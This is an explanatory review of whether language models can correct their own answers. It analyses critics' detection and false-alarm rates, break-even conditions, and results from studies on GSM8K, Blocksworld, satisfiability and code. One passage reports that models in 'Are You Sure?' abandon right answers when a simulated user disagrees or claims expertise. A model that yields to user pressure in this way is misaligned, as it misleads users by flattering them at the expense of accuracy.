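
Samanta and colleagues measured the effect when models judged their own answers. On the first check, the models flagged 55% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Over later rounds, the detection rate rose almost steadily, but the false-alarm rate also rose sharply. In another run, the models flagged an average of 68% of wrong answers and 33% of right ones across all rounds. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, d/f, therefore fell from about 5 to about 2, though the exact size of the change is uncertain because the two runs used somewhat different prompts. By the end, the loop had broken 10.9% of the initially right answers and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

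A critic can show this decline without changing. Suppose it flags 2% of right answers that look ordinary and 28% of right answers that look odd, and the two kinds are equally common. Its false-alarm rate on the first check is 15%, and 14 of every 15 right answers it flags look odd. If revision leaves the flagged right answers as they are, the false-alarm rate when the critic checks them again is 26%. This selection effect could account for much of what Samanta and colleagues found, though they don't separate it from a real loss of judgement.

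Accuracy can also rise and then fall if the rates change between rounds, which cannot happen with fixed rates and a positive α. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports average scores on six benchmarks for two small Qwen3 models over up to three correction rounds. Most of the improvement for both models came in the first round. When every revision replaced the previous answer, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked in round two. Its score fell slightly in round three but stayed above its round-one score.

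Coding agents show something similar even with feedback from the previous attempt. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) scores long programming tasks with tests that failed before the agent began and should now pass, and tests that already passed and should keep passing. Agents did better on the initially failing tests with each attempt. On the tests that already passed, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95% at the second attempt to 90% at the third, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 85% to 80%, while GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 95% to 100%. These figures are all multiples of five, so each change may come from a single task. Still, a last attempt that edits more of the program to fix the remaining failures has more chances to break working code.

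### Combining the rates of different steps

Later rounds are often designed to differ from the first, for instance by having a second model check the revised answer. We can predict the result by measuring each step's rates separately and combining them, provided that each step's rates depend only on whether the answer it receives is right.

Reitich tested this with a two-step chain on three sets of 600 problems. Mistral, an open model, solved arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations, then solved them again after seeing Llama 3.2's solutions. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the answers and replaced any it judged wrong. Reitich measured how often answers that started right or wrong ended up right or wrong, and compared these rates with the ones implied by combining the rates for each step.

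If the rates come from the same problems, they always reproduce the overall final accuracy, so that agreement doesn't show whether an answer's earlier history still matters once we know whether it was correct after the first step. On average, the history mattered little, but in the worst group of problems one of the combined probabilities was off by 13 percentage points.

Predicting new problems was harder. With a single set of rates for all kinds of problems, the combined prediction for one new problem set was 12 points too high on linear equations, 11 points too high on the most complex arithmetic, and too low on everything simpler. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut the two large errors to 2 and 6 points. So it's risky to multiply average rates through a long chain, especially when the questions vary widely in difficulty.

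### Adding errors to a correct critic

The studies so far measured whatever critic the model already had. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) controlled the critic's accuracy directly. The experiment used Vicuna-7b, a small open model from 2023, and BBQ, a set of three-choice questions that test for social stereotypes. For example, a question may ask which of two people was uncomfortable using a phone when the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown".

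They first built a perfect critic by checking the model's answer against the answer key and telling the model whether it was right. They then reversed the critic's verdict 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Final performance fell almost linearly as the share of wrong verdicts rose.

A straight line is what the one-round formula predicts. If the critic is wrong a fraction n of the time, its detection rate is 1 − n and its false-alarm rate is n, so the change in accuracy is:

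(1 − p)·r − n·[(1 − p)·r + p·b]

As long as r and b don't depend on n, each additional wrong verdict lowers the score by the same amount, so the score after revision falls in a straight line, with no sudden jump at any level of critic accuracy. The threshold is the point where this line crosses the score without revision, and it depends on p, r and b.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. The model benefited from at most three rounds with the perfect critic, but its performance began to deteriorate after about one round when it critiqued itself. Their loop keeps earlier answers and critiques in the model's context, so a mistaken critique can keep influencing later revisions, whereas in the two-state model only the latest answer matters. In a related experiment, they trained a small network to improve its predictions using earlier attempts and their scores, and its errors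 grew much larger when they replaced many of the scores with random ones.

The limit of three rounds may be partly due to the questions having only three options. Once a perfect critic has rejected two wrong answers, a model that remembers those rejections has only the right answer left, so further critique can't help. Open-ended problems don't have this limit, because the model can keep producing new wrong answers.

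### When to stop

If the rates were fixed, a helpful loop would keep improving accuracy, but by less each round. A developer would stop when the next gain was too small to justify another round. In the 100-answer example, the first four rounds add 5.0, 2.8, 1.6 and 0.9 points, so a developer who wants at least one point per round would stop after the third.

Because the rates change, the developer should compare the number of repaired and spoiled answers in each round and stop when they are equal. The critic also needs a higher d/f as accuracy rises. In the example, if revision stays the same and the critic reconsiders every answer, the required d/f goes from 1.5 in the first round to 2.1 in the second and 2.7 in the third. When a model relies on its own critique, one round is a sensible default, and the developer should add a second only with evidence that it still repairs more answers than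 it spoils. Extra rounds are much safer with a perfect or nearly perfect external critic, although the model may soon run out of errors it can repair.

Stopping work on each answer once the critic accepts it gives a different result from revising every answer for a fixed number of rounds. With the example's rates held constant and no limit on rounds, a model that starts at 80% ends at 88.1% instead of 91.4%, because the loop never revises errors that the critic has accepted. A model that starts at 97% ends at 96.4% instead of 91.4%, because the critic accepts most of its right answers before revision can make them wrong. Final accuracy now depends on starting accuracy. For an accurate model, stopping on acceptance removes most of the harm, but the loop still lowers accuracy, so the model still needs a better critic.

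When the model never accepts an answer, it is usually better to return the original than the last revision. In the cases where the loop in Samanta and colleagues' experiment ran out of rounds, it had broken 77% of the initially right answers and fixed only 5% of the initially wrong ones. When the model flagged an answer but couldn't find a faulty step, the figures were 51% and 2%. The researchers therefore had the system keep a revision only if the model had accepted it, and otherwise return the original answer. With that rule, the loop fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round.

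## Why did early models fail to correct their own reasoning?

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Over the next year and a half, follow-up experiments on reasoning problems mostly found the opposite. The models tested, chiefly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because many report enough numbers to check against the break-even condition.

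### The same models with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles). For the first two, GPT-3.5 answered the full sets and GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 questions. Both models answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions.

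After each answer, the model received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." It then had to improve the answer based on the problems it found. This process ran for up to two rounds. In one version, the model decided whether to keep its answer, and in the other, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Own judgement, round 1 | Own judgement, round 2 | With answer key |
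|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The answer key accounts for the whole difference between the last column and the two before it. It sets the false-alarm rate to zero and the detection rate to 100%, so the gain measures only how often the model can fix an answer already identified as wrong. GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its GSM8K errors this way.

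Multiple-choice tests overstate a model's ability to correct answers it is told are wrong. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and each "wrong" from the answer key eliminates one. A model that guessed at random from the remaining four would find the right one within two attempts half the time. That alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

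Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell by half, so it must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. At a base accuracy of 75.8%, a round of self-correction that changes more than 32% of the right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so the review prompt pushes the model towards another option.

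The instruction to "find problems" assumes that there are some, which probably raises the false-alarm rate. The researchers therefore tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one that told the model its answer might be correct or incorrect. Across two benchmarks and two rounds, all 24 scores were below those for the models' first answers. The size of the drop depended on the wording. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt but only to 58.0% with another. The prompt with the smaller drop on GSM8K then gave Llama 2 its worst result on CommonSenseQA, 24.0%, down from 64.0%.

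Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 got about 11 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right after the first round of self-correction, and GPT-4 Turbo's smallest losses were one question in 200. In those cases, it is safer to conclude that self-correction didn't help than that it did harm.

### How many right answers did GPT-4 spoil?

Reitich could tell from the before-and-after totals only that GPT-4 changed between eight and 17 answers on GSM8K from right to wrong. In the run with the answer key, GPT-4 could not spoil any right answers, so the rise from 191 to 195 correct answers means that it repaired exactly four errors.

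This suggests a narrower range for the first run. If GPT-4 fixed only four of its nine errors when told which answers were wrong, it probably fixed no more than about four when it had to find them itself. In that case, it changed roughly eight to twelve right answers to wrong ones. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small and GPT-4's answers varied randomly from run to run.

With four corrections available, GPT-4 could change at most four of its 191 right answers (2%) to wrong ones without lowering its accuracy. It changed at least 4% of them.

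### Better than guessing, and still harmful

A critic can have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and still be far below the threshold. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on their answers to seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but they all lost accuracy, by 17 percentage points on average.

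GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer. But it started at 88.4% accuracy, with 7.6 right answers for every wrong one. To avoid losing accuracy, it had to be at least 7.6 times as likely to change a wrong answer, and more than that if some of the wrong answers it changed were still wrong afterward. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Claude 1.3 changed 71.4% of its wrong answers and 59.9% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.2 when it needed about 3, and its accuracy fell by 35.1 points.

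In three of the five challenges, a simulated user disagreed with the answer, once while claiming a PhD, so some of the changes reflect the models' tendency to agree with users rather than self-critique. When the challenge was only "Are you sure?", the models changed 36.4% of wrong answers and 24.8% of right ones, and their accuracy fell by 8.1 points. Adding "I don't think so" raised both rates by about 30 points and increased the loss to 22.9 points. When a model is usually right, an equal rise in both rates affects more right answers than wrong ones, so accuracy falls.

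### Puzzles and plans that a program can check

To test the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks for which that is clearly true of ordinary software:

- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
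- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it using a separate prompt, and tried again if it found a fault. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a solution or after 15 rounds, and only the last solution counted. In a second version, a sound verifier checked the solutions instead and reported the first error. There were 100 problems of each kind.

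The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of GPT-4's checking.

| Task | First answer | Own critique | Sound verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 81.5% | 15.5% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 89.6% | 20.7% |

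The critics in the top two rows have the highest detection rates of the four because they reject almost everything, right or wrong. Their Youden indices are within 0.03 of zero.

In an earlier version of the graph-colouring experiment, reported in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 runs but never recognised it as correct. In 39 of those runs, it wrongly claimed that connected points shared a colour, then replaced the correct colouring. The other correct colouring was kept only because it came in the last round. GPT-4 approved a solution in just four runs, and all four solutions were wrong.

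The written criticism mattered much less than the verdict. If GPT-4 had still written the same criticism but a sound verifier had stopped those runs at the first correct colouring, the score would have been 40%, about what GPT-4 scored when the verifier also supplied accurate feedback.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4's self-critique fell short of the sound verifier for the opposite reason. Valmeekam and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on 100 problems, and GPT-4 again improved from 40% to 55%, compared with 88% when VAL checked the plans. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 plans that were still invalid at the end, so the main problem was missed errors, which ended the loop too early.

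Those counts seem to give GPT-4 a detection rate of only 16% (seven of the 45 invalid plans) and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Both are far below the rates in the table because Valmeekam and colleagues judged the critic only on the final plans. The loop sends every rejected plan back for revision, so the critic has approved nearly all the plans left at the end. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the critic's error rates, but they do describe what a user would receive. Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 41% were invalid.

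### Does the threshold predict these results?

The break-even condition also needs the repair and break rates, which the experiments don't report. We can roughly estimate the repair rate from the sound-verifier runs. In graph colouring, GPT-4 later solved 21 of the 84 problems it first got wrong, with up to 15 further attempts at each, or about 1.9% per attempt. The same calculation gives 0.3% for Mystery Blocksworld, 9.7% for Blocksworld and 2.8% for Game of 24. If we also assume that revising a right answer always breaks it, the condition gives the d/f needed in the first round, and following the loop for 15 rounds gives a predicted final score.

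| Task | d/f needed in round 1 | d/f achieved | Predicted final score | Actual final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 10 | 0.98 | 2% | 2% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15 | 1.02 | under 1% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 6.9 | 5.3 | 51% | 55% |
| Game of 24 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 17% | 3% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4's critic needed to flag wrong answers at 10 times the rate it flagged right ones (d/f = 10) for self-correction to help, but it did no better than chance. The threshold was this high because GPT-4 was about 50 times as likely to break a flagged right answer as to repair a flagged wrong one. This outweighed the fact that GPT-4 got most of these problems wrong, which on its own would lower the threshold.

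In Blocksworld, the critic is slightly less accurate than it needs to be for the first round to help, but the predicted score still rises because the loop stops when the critic approves a plan. Most correct plans are approved at the first check, so later rounds can spoil few of them while still repairing wrong ones. The prediction is sensitive to the repair rate. When feedback from the sound verifier indicated only that a plan was wrong, without naming the error, GPT-4 reached 60% instead of 87%. The lower repair rate this implies would reduce the predicted score to 40%.

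The formula fails for Game of 24. GPT-4's critic was more than twice as good as the formula requires, so the score should have risen to about 17%.

### Why Game of 24 fell despite a fairly good critic

The most likely explanation is that the critic was worse at judging GPT-4's own answers than its overall error rates suggest. Stechly and colleagues measured those rates on 4,100 expressions. They constructed 4,000 of these themselves, some correct, some with one wrong number or operation, and some random. The other 100 came from GPT-4, and the critic judged only 71% of them correctly, compared with 87% overall.

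The published counts imply that GPT-4 missed between 26% and 41% of the errors in its own expressions, compared with 10% of errors overall. Perhaps whatever led GPT-4 to propose an expression that didn't equal 24 also led it to accept that expression when checking.

If a loop stops on approval, it makes no further attempts once the critic misses an error. If GPT-4 had caught errors at the overall detection rate, it would have revised a typical unsolved puzzle about seven times. At the detection rates for its own expressions, it would have made between one and three revisions, and the predicted score drops to between 7% and 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to misleading criticism, since GPT-4 often suggested incorrect solutions, and some may be due to chance. The fall from 5% to 3% is only two puzzles out of 100, too few to show that self-critique did any harm. The difference between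 3% and the sound verifier's 38% is much too large to be chance.

In a further experiment, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 could check this arithmetic well when told to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Its detection rate rose to 99.8%, its false-alarm rate fell to 4.3%, and the loop's score rose from 3% to 32%. The calculation above predicts a score of about 36% at those rates. The critic also produced 17 times as much output.

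Step-by-step checking did not make self-correction work on the other tasks. In graph colouring, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 95.8% to 60.2%, but the self-correction loop then solved no problems. A critic with that false-alarm rate should have approved about six of GPT-4's 16 correct first answers. The test set may again explain the mismatch, because an algorithm rather than GPT-4 produced 100 of its 118 correct colourings.

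Stechly and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't benefit when a problem is computationally easier to check than to solve, because the model does something closer to retrieving familiar text. Results on Game of 24 are evidence against the strong form of this claim, since GPT-4 checked solutions nearly perfectly but solved only 5% of the puzzles at the first attempt. But a task that is easy for a short program can still be hard for a model. GPT-4 couldn't reliably check a graph colouring, which requires going through a couple of dozen connections without inventing any. Later models did much better at criticising their own Blocksworld plans.

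### What the reported successes had depended on

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 to learn why some papers had reported success. They concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that prompting a model to critique itself improved its answers on general tasks. Most of the reported successes relied on the answer key or on a weak first attempt.

The HotpotQA experiment in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) relied on the answer key. The system, in which the model writes a short reflection on each failed attempt and reads it before trying again, raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Between attempts, the software compared the model's answer with the key and told the model whether it was right, without revealing the correct answer. The model retried only the questions it had got wrong, so the false-alarm rate was zero by design, as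 in the last column of the first table. The reflections may still have helped the model correct its errors, since retrying the failed questions without them solved none.

Self-Refine, another well-known method from 2023, benefited from a weak first attempt. In one of its tests, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. Correction raised the published score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% without correction. Applying Self-Refine's correction step to those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

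A poor first prompt makes self-correction look good because it makes the break-even condition easier to meet. It lowers base accuracy, so there are fewer right answers to spoil, and it creates errors that are unusually easy to detect and repair. Kamoi and colleagues do allow that some tasks are easier for the model to check than to answer, such as listing politicians born in New York, where it can check each name separately.

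### What outside feedback did to the two error rates

Researchers agreed much more about external feedback. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers when they have reliable feedback of this kind. Different sources of feedback reduce different types of errors by the critic.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested the same correction loop with and without tools, using Google search as the tool for factual questions. On AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% when it could search during the critique, but only to 55.2% when it had to supply the evidence from memory. On HotpotQA, its score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and to 33.1% without.

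Search made the critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gou and colleagues measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Search raised this from 71% to 83% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 81% on AmbigNQ. Unlike a stricter prompt, this kind of improvement lets a critic catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Without search, the critic's verdicts on the TriviaQA benchmark were right 83.8% of the time, which is worse than the 86.4% it would have scored by approving every answer.

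Correction with search still produced false alarms. Gou and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA answers that were still marked wrong after correction. Ten had been right until the system changed them. In another 12 cases, the model had declined to answer, mostly because it couldn't find enough evidence.

Part of the gain from search may come from giving the model information it lacked the first time. To test this, Gou and colleagues also corrected answers that GPT-3.5 had written with the help of search. Scores still rose on AmbigNQ, from 52.0% to 60.4%, but fell on HotpotQA, from 39.1% to 37.9%.

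A code interpreter is a narrower kind of critic that reliably catches programs that crash and rarely flags correct ones, but it cannot detect whether a program that runs is solving the right problem. Gou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short programs to solve GSM8K problems. The correction loop fixed 32.2% of the wrong answers and made 4.3% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would help any model with a base accuracy below about 88%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2%. The loop fixed 57% of the programs that gave absurd results, such as a negative number of objects, but only 27% of those with ordinary reasoning errors, which were by far the most common.

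The interpreter accounted for only a small part of that gain, because GPT-3.5 reached 77.0% without it. Kamoi and colleagues list the version without tools among the negative results. That classification fits the older model text-davinci-003, which fell from 70.1% to 68.3%, but it doesn't fit GPT-3.5, which improved.

Good tests can reduce both error rates. A correct program passes every correct test, so tests supplied with a problem should raise no false alarms. Their detection rate depends on how much of the program's behaviour they cover. Tests that the model writes itself are less reliable, since a mistaken test will reject a correct program. Shinn and colleagues used self-written tests and raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%. Of the programs that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, a similar benchmark.

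## When does self-correction work without outside feedback?

Self-critique raised GPT-4's success rate on Blocksworld from 40% to 55%. Bohnet and colleagues got much larger gains on the same kind of problem with models from October 2024 and no outside checker. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller open model, didn't improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics, a set of package-delivery problems.

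### Checking a plan one action at a time

The model first writes a plan, usually with 16 solved examples in its prompt, and then critiques the plan in a separate call. If it judges the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the software adds the plan and the critique to the prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times. The validator VAL scores the last plan only after the loop ends.

The critique prompt includes a formal definition of the problem, which lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action) and its effects. For every action in the plan, the model must look up the preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. In one published example, the model worked through eight legal actions and rejected the plan at the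 ninth, which was to pick up a block that had another block on it.

Bohnet and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them one after another and running each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Critique prompt | First plan | Final plan | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the problem definition | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
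| Also without the three-step checking procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asked the model to reason step by step, but not to go through every action, and almost the whole gain disappeared. The number of calls fell too. Each problem takes at least two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, and extra calls mean that the critic rejected a plan. So with a vaguer prompt, the critic probably approved more wrong plans and ended the loop early, as GPT-4 had done.

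The planning prompt instructed the model to give only the plan, so the critique was its first chance to work through the actions in writing. This plausibly explains why a model that can correct its plan didn't get it right the first time. It also means part of the gain might disappear if the model could check its plan before answering.

### How accurate was the planning critic?

Bohnet and colleagues found that the critic very rarely rejected a correct plan, and that most of its mistakes were missed errors. We can estimate what share of errors the critic caught by comparing the final scores with those from a version that used the validator as the critic.

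| Problems | First plan | Self-critique | Validator as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

These self-critique scores come from one critique per plan, while the 89.3% came from a vote over five critiques. In Mini-grid, a robot must use keys to find its way through rooms.

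A plan can't be repaired unless the critic flags it. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, self-critique fixed at least 71% of the wrong first plans, so the critic must have flagged at least that many. The true rate is probably higher, because some flagged plans stayed wrong. It was about 86% if nearly all the validator's repairs came in the first revision, and about 96% if each revision was equally likely to succeed. The same calculation gives 63% to 88% for problems with up to seven blocks, where plans tend to be longer and the critic has more to track.

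On the smaller problems, the equal-success assumption implies that each revision repaired about 16% of the wrong plans. If revising a correct plan always breaks it, the critic's detection rate must be about 6 times its false-alarm rate (d/f ≈ 6). GPT-4's critic had a detection rate of 71%, so it could flag up to about 12% of correct plans and still help in the first round. It flagged 15.5%, slightly above that limit.

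Using a newer model was not enough to produce this improvement. Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the earlier GPT-4 studies. Accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 19.2% on problems in ordinary English. It rose from 40.3% to 47.3% on problems in the formal planning language, a smaller gain than GPT-4's. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

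Checking every step is risky because one mistaken objection is enough to reject a correct plan. A critic that wrongly rejects 1% of legal actions will reject about 10% of correct ten-action plans, and one that wrongly rejects 5% will reject about 40%. The method therefore needs a model that makes very few mistakes on each check, which may be why it helped Gemma little.

Some of the paper's largest gains are less impressive. On Movie, one of several small planning sets with 21 problems each, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 100%. But earlier work had already scored 100% on it by prompting a model to reason step by step, without critique, so the first attempt was unusually weak.

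### Logic, hard reasoning and word games

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on a wider range of tasks. Their clearest success was on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. One published example has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution can take a lot of search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

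The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The figures for repaired and spoiled answers are shares of all answers.

| Model | Satisfiability accuracy | Repaired / spoiled | BBEH accuracy | Repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% / 2.1% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 8.5% / 9.75% |
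| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% / 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.75% / 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5% / 0.4% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 7.0% / 3.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6% / 0.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 15.5% / 9.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% / 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0% / 2.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently on the two tasks. On satisfiability, it began with 177 right answers and 57 wrong ones. It corrected 42 of the wrong answers, a correction rate of 74%, and spoiled none of the right ones, a corruption rate of zero. It would have stayed above break-even even if it had spoiled 41 right answers, or 23% of them.

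If self-correction spoiled 1.7% of correct answers, a sample of 177 correct answers would show none spoiled about one time in 20, so we can't conclude that the true rate is zero. But even at 1.7%, self-correction would help on similar problems as long as base accuracy was below about 98%.

On the BBEH questions, Haiku began with 140 right answers and 260 wrong ones. It repaired 51 and spoiled 53, so c is 19.6% and g is 37.9%. The required correction rate is:

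c > (0.35/0.65) × 37.9% = 20.4%

Haiku falls just short of breaking even. The break-even base accuracy is 34.1%, and its actual base accuracy was 35%. A difference of two questions could easily be chance. If a model ignored its first answer and answered again, a question would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Haiku's results look much like that, which suggests that its critique added little or no information about which answers were wrong.

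Self-correction can raise accuracy even when it spoils most of the right answers, if there are few enough of them. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 initially got 27 right. Self-correction spoiled 17 of those answers but fixed 30 of the 173 wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 22%. The gain is weak evidence of reasoning ability, since random guessing would also score 20% on questions with five options.

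In Wordle, where players guess a hidden word from clues about its letters, a model can check a proposed guess against the earlier clues. Stav and colleagues score a win on the first turn as 1 and a failure as 0. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 45% of its guesses on review, and its score rose from 0.088 to 0.275. Mistral Large changed none of its guesses and did not improve.

### Are checkable tasks easier to correct?

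BBEH contains 23 kinds of task, so Stav and colleagues could compare gains within one benchmark. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each kind of task on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from self-correction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the rating for ease of verification and 0.54 with the rating for reasoning.

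Tasks that scored low on both gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on film recommendation, one of these tasks, and rose by 13.4 on working out who is lying in a chain of statements. But the most checkable task, completing sequences of brackets, gained only 3.1 points, while logic-grid puzzles, rated moderately checkable, gained the most, at 16.2 points.

Base accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). This is consistent with the break-even condition, which describes the effect of changing base accuracy while the correction and corruption rates stay fixed. Those rates differed greatly between tasks. An answer that is easy to check probably improves both rates, because the model can find real errors more easily and has a reason to leave a right answer alone.

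These results warrant caution because the ratings come from language models, and the correlation with checkability was significant for only three of the five models individually. A more careful first prompt might also have produced some of the satisfiability gain without a second look, because the review prompt includes an instruction to check the clauses one by one, whereas the first prompt only includes instructions to analyse the formula and find an assignment.

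### Average gains can hide a break-even result

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers general knowledge, maths and code. In one method, Self-Refine, a model gives itself feedback and revises its output, often several times. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six datasets with reported results. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonSenseQA. So a benchmark average for "self-correction" depends heavily on which methods it includes.

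Some of the gains come from weak first answers. Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, but the first answers scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, while asking the model to reason step by step gave 92.0% in a single call. But on the harder MATH problems, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while Self-Refine raised it by 6.7.

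Tie and colleagues directly measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones. In one method they tested, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its answer, answers them, and then revises. With this method, Claude corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones, which Tie and colleagues describe as effective correction with little misjudgement. Whether these rates raise overall accuracy depends on how often Claude's first answers are right.

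| Dataset | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even base accuracy | Claude's base accuracy | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | 32.3% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 88.3% | +0.2 points |

Claude was almost exactly at break-even on two of the three datasets, so correcting half the errors on HotpotQA would have gained practically nothing. The calculation is approximate because the answers Claude corrected came from several models, and it may treat its own answers differently. Still, a corruption rate of 7% or 8% is not small for a model that is right more than 80% of the time.

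Tie and colleagues also found that self-correction did little for most of the reasoning models they tested, which work through a problem at length before answering. They suggest that these models already correct themselves as they reason. Reasoning models also start with higher accuracy on many tasks, which raises the threshold. Stav and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro gained much less than the weaker models on BBEH.

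### Finding bugs in working programs

Self-critique has done badly on code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench programming problems. Critics flagged working programs as flawed, and the model introduced real bugs when it tried to fix them. Accuracy did not reliably improve and often fell. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the critic made this worse. It also cost more overall, because the smaller critics triggered more revisions.

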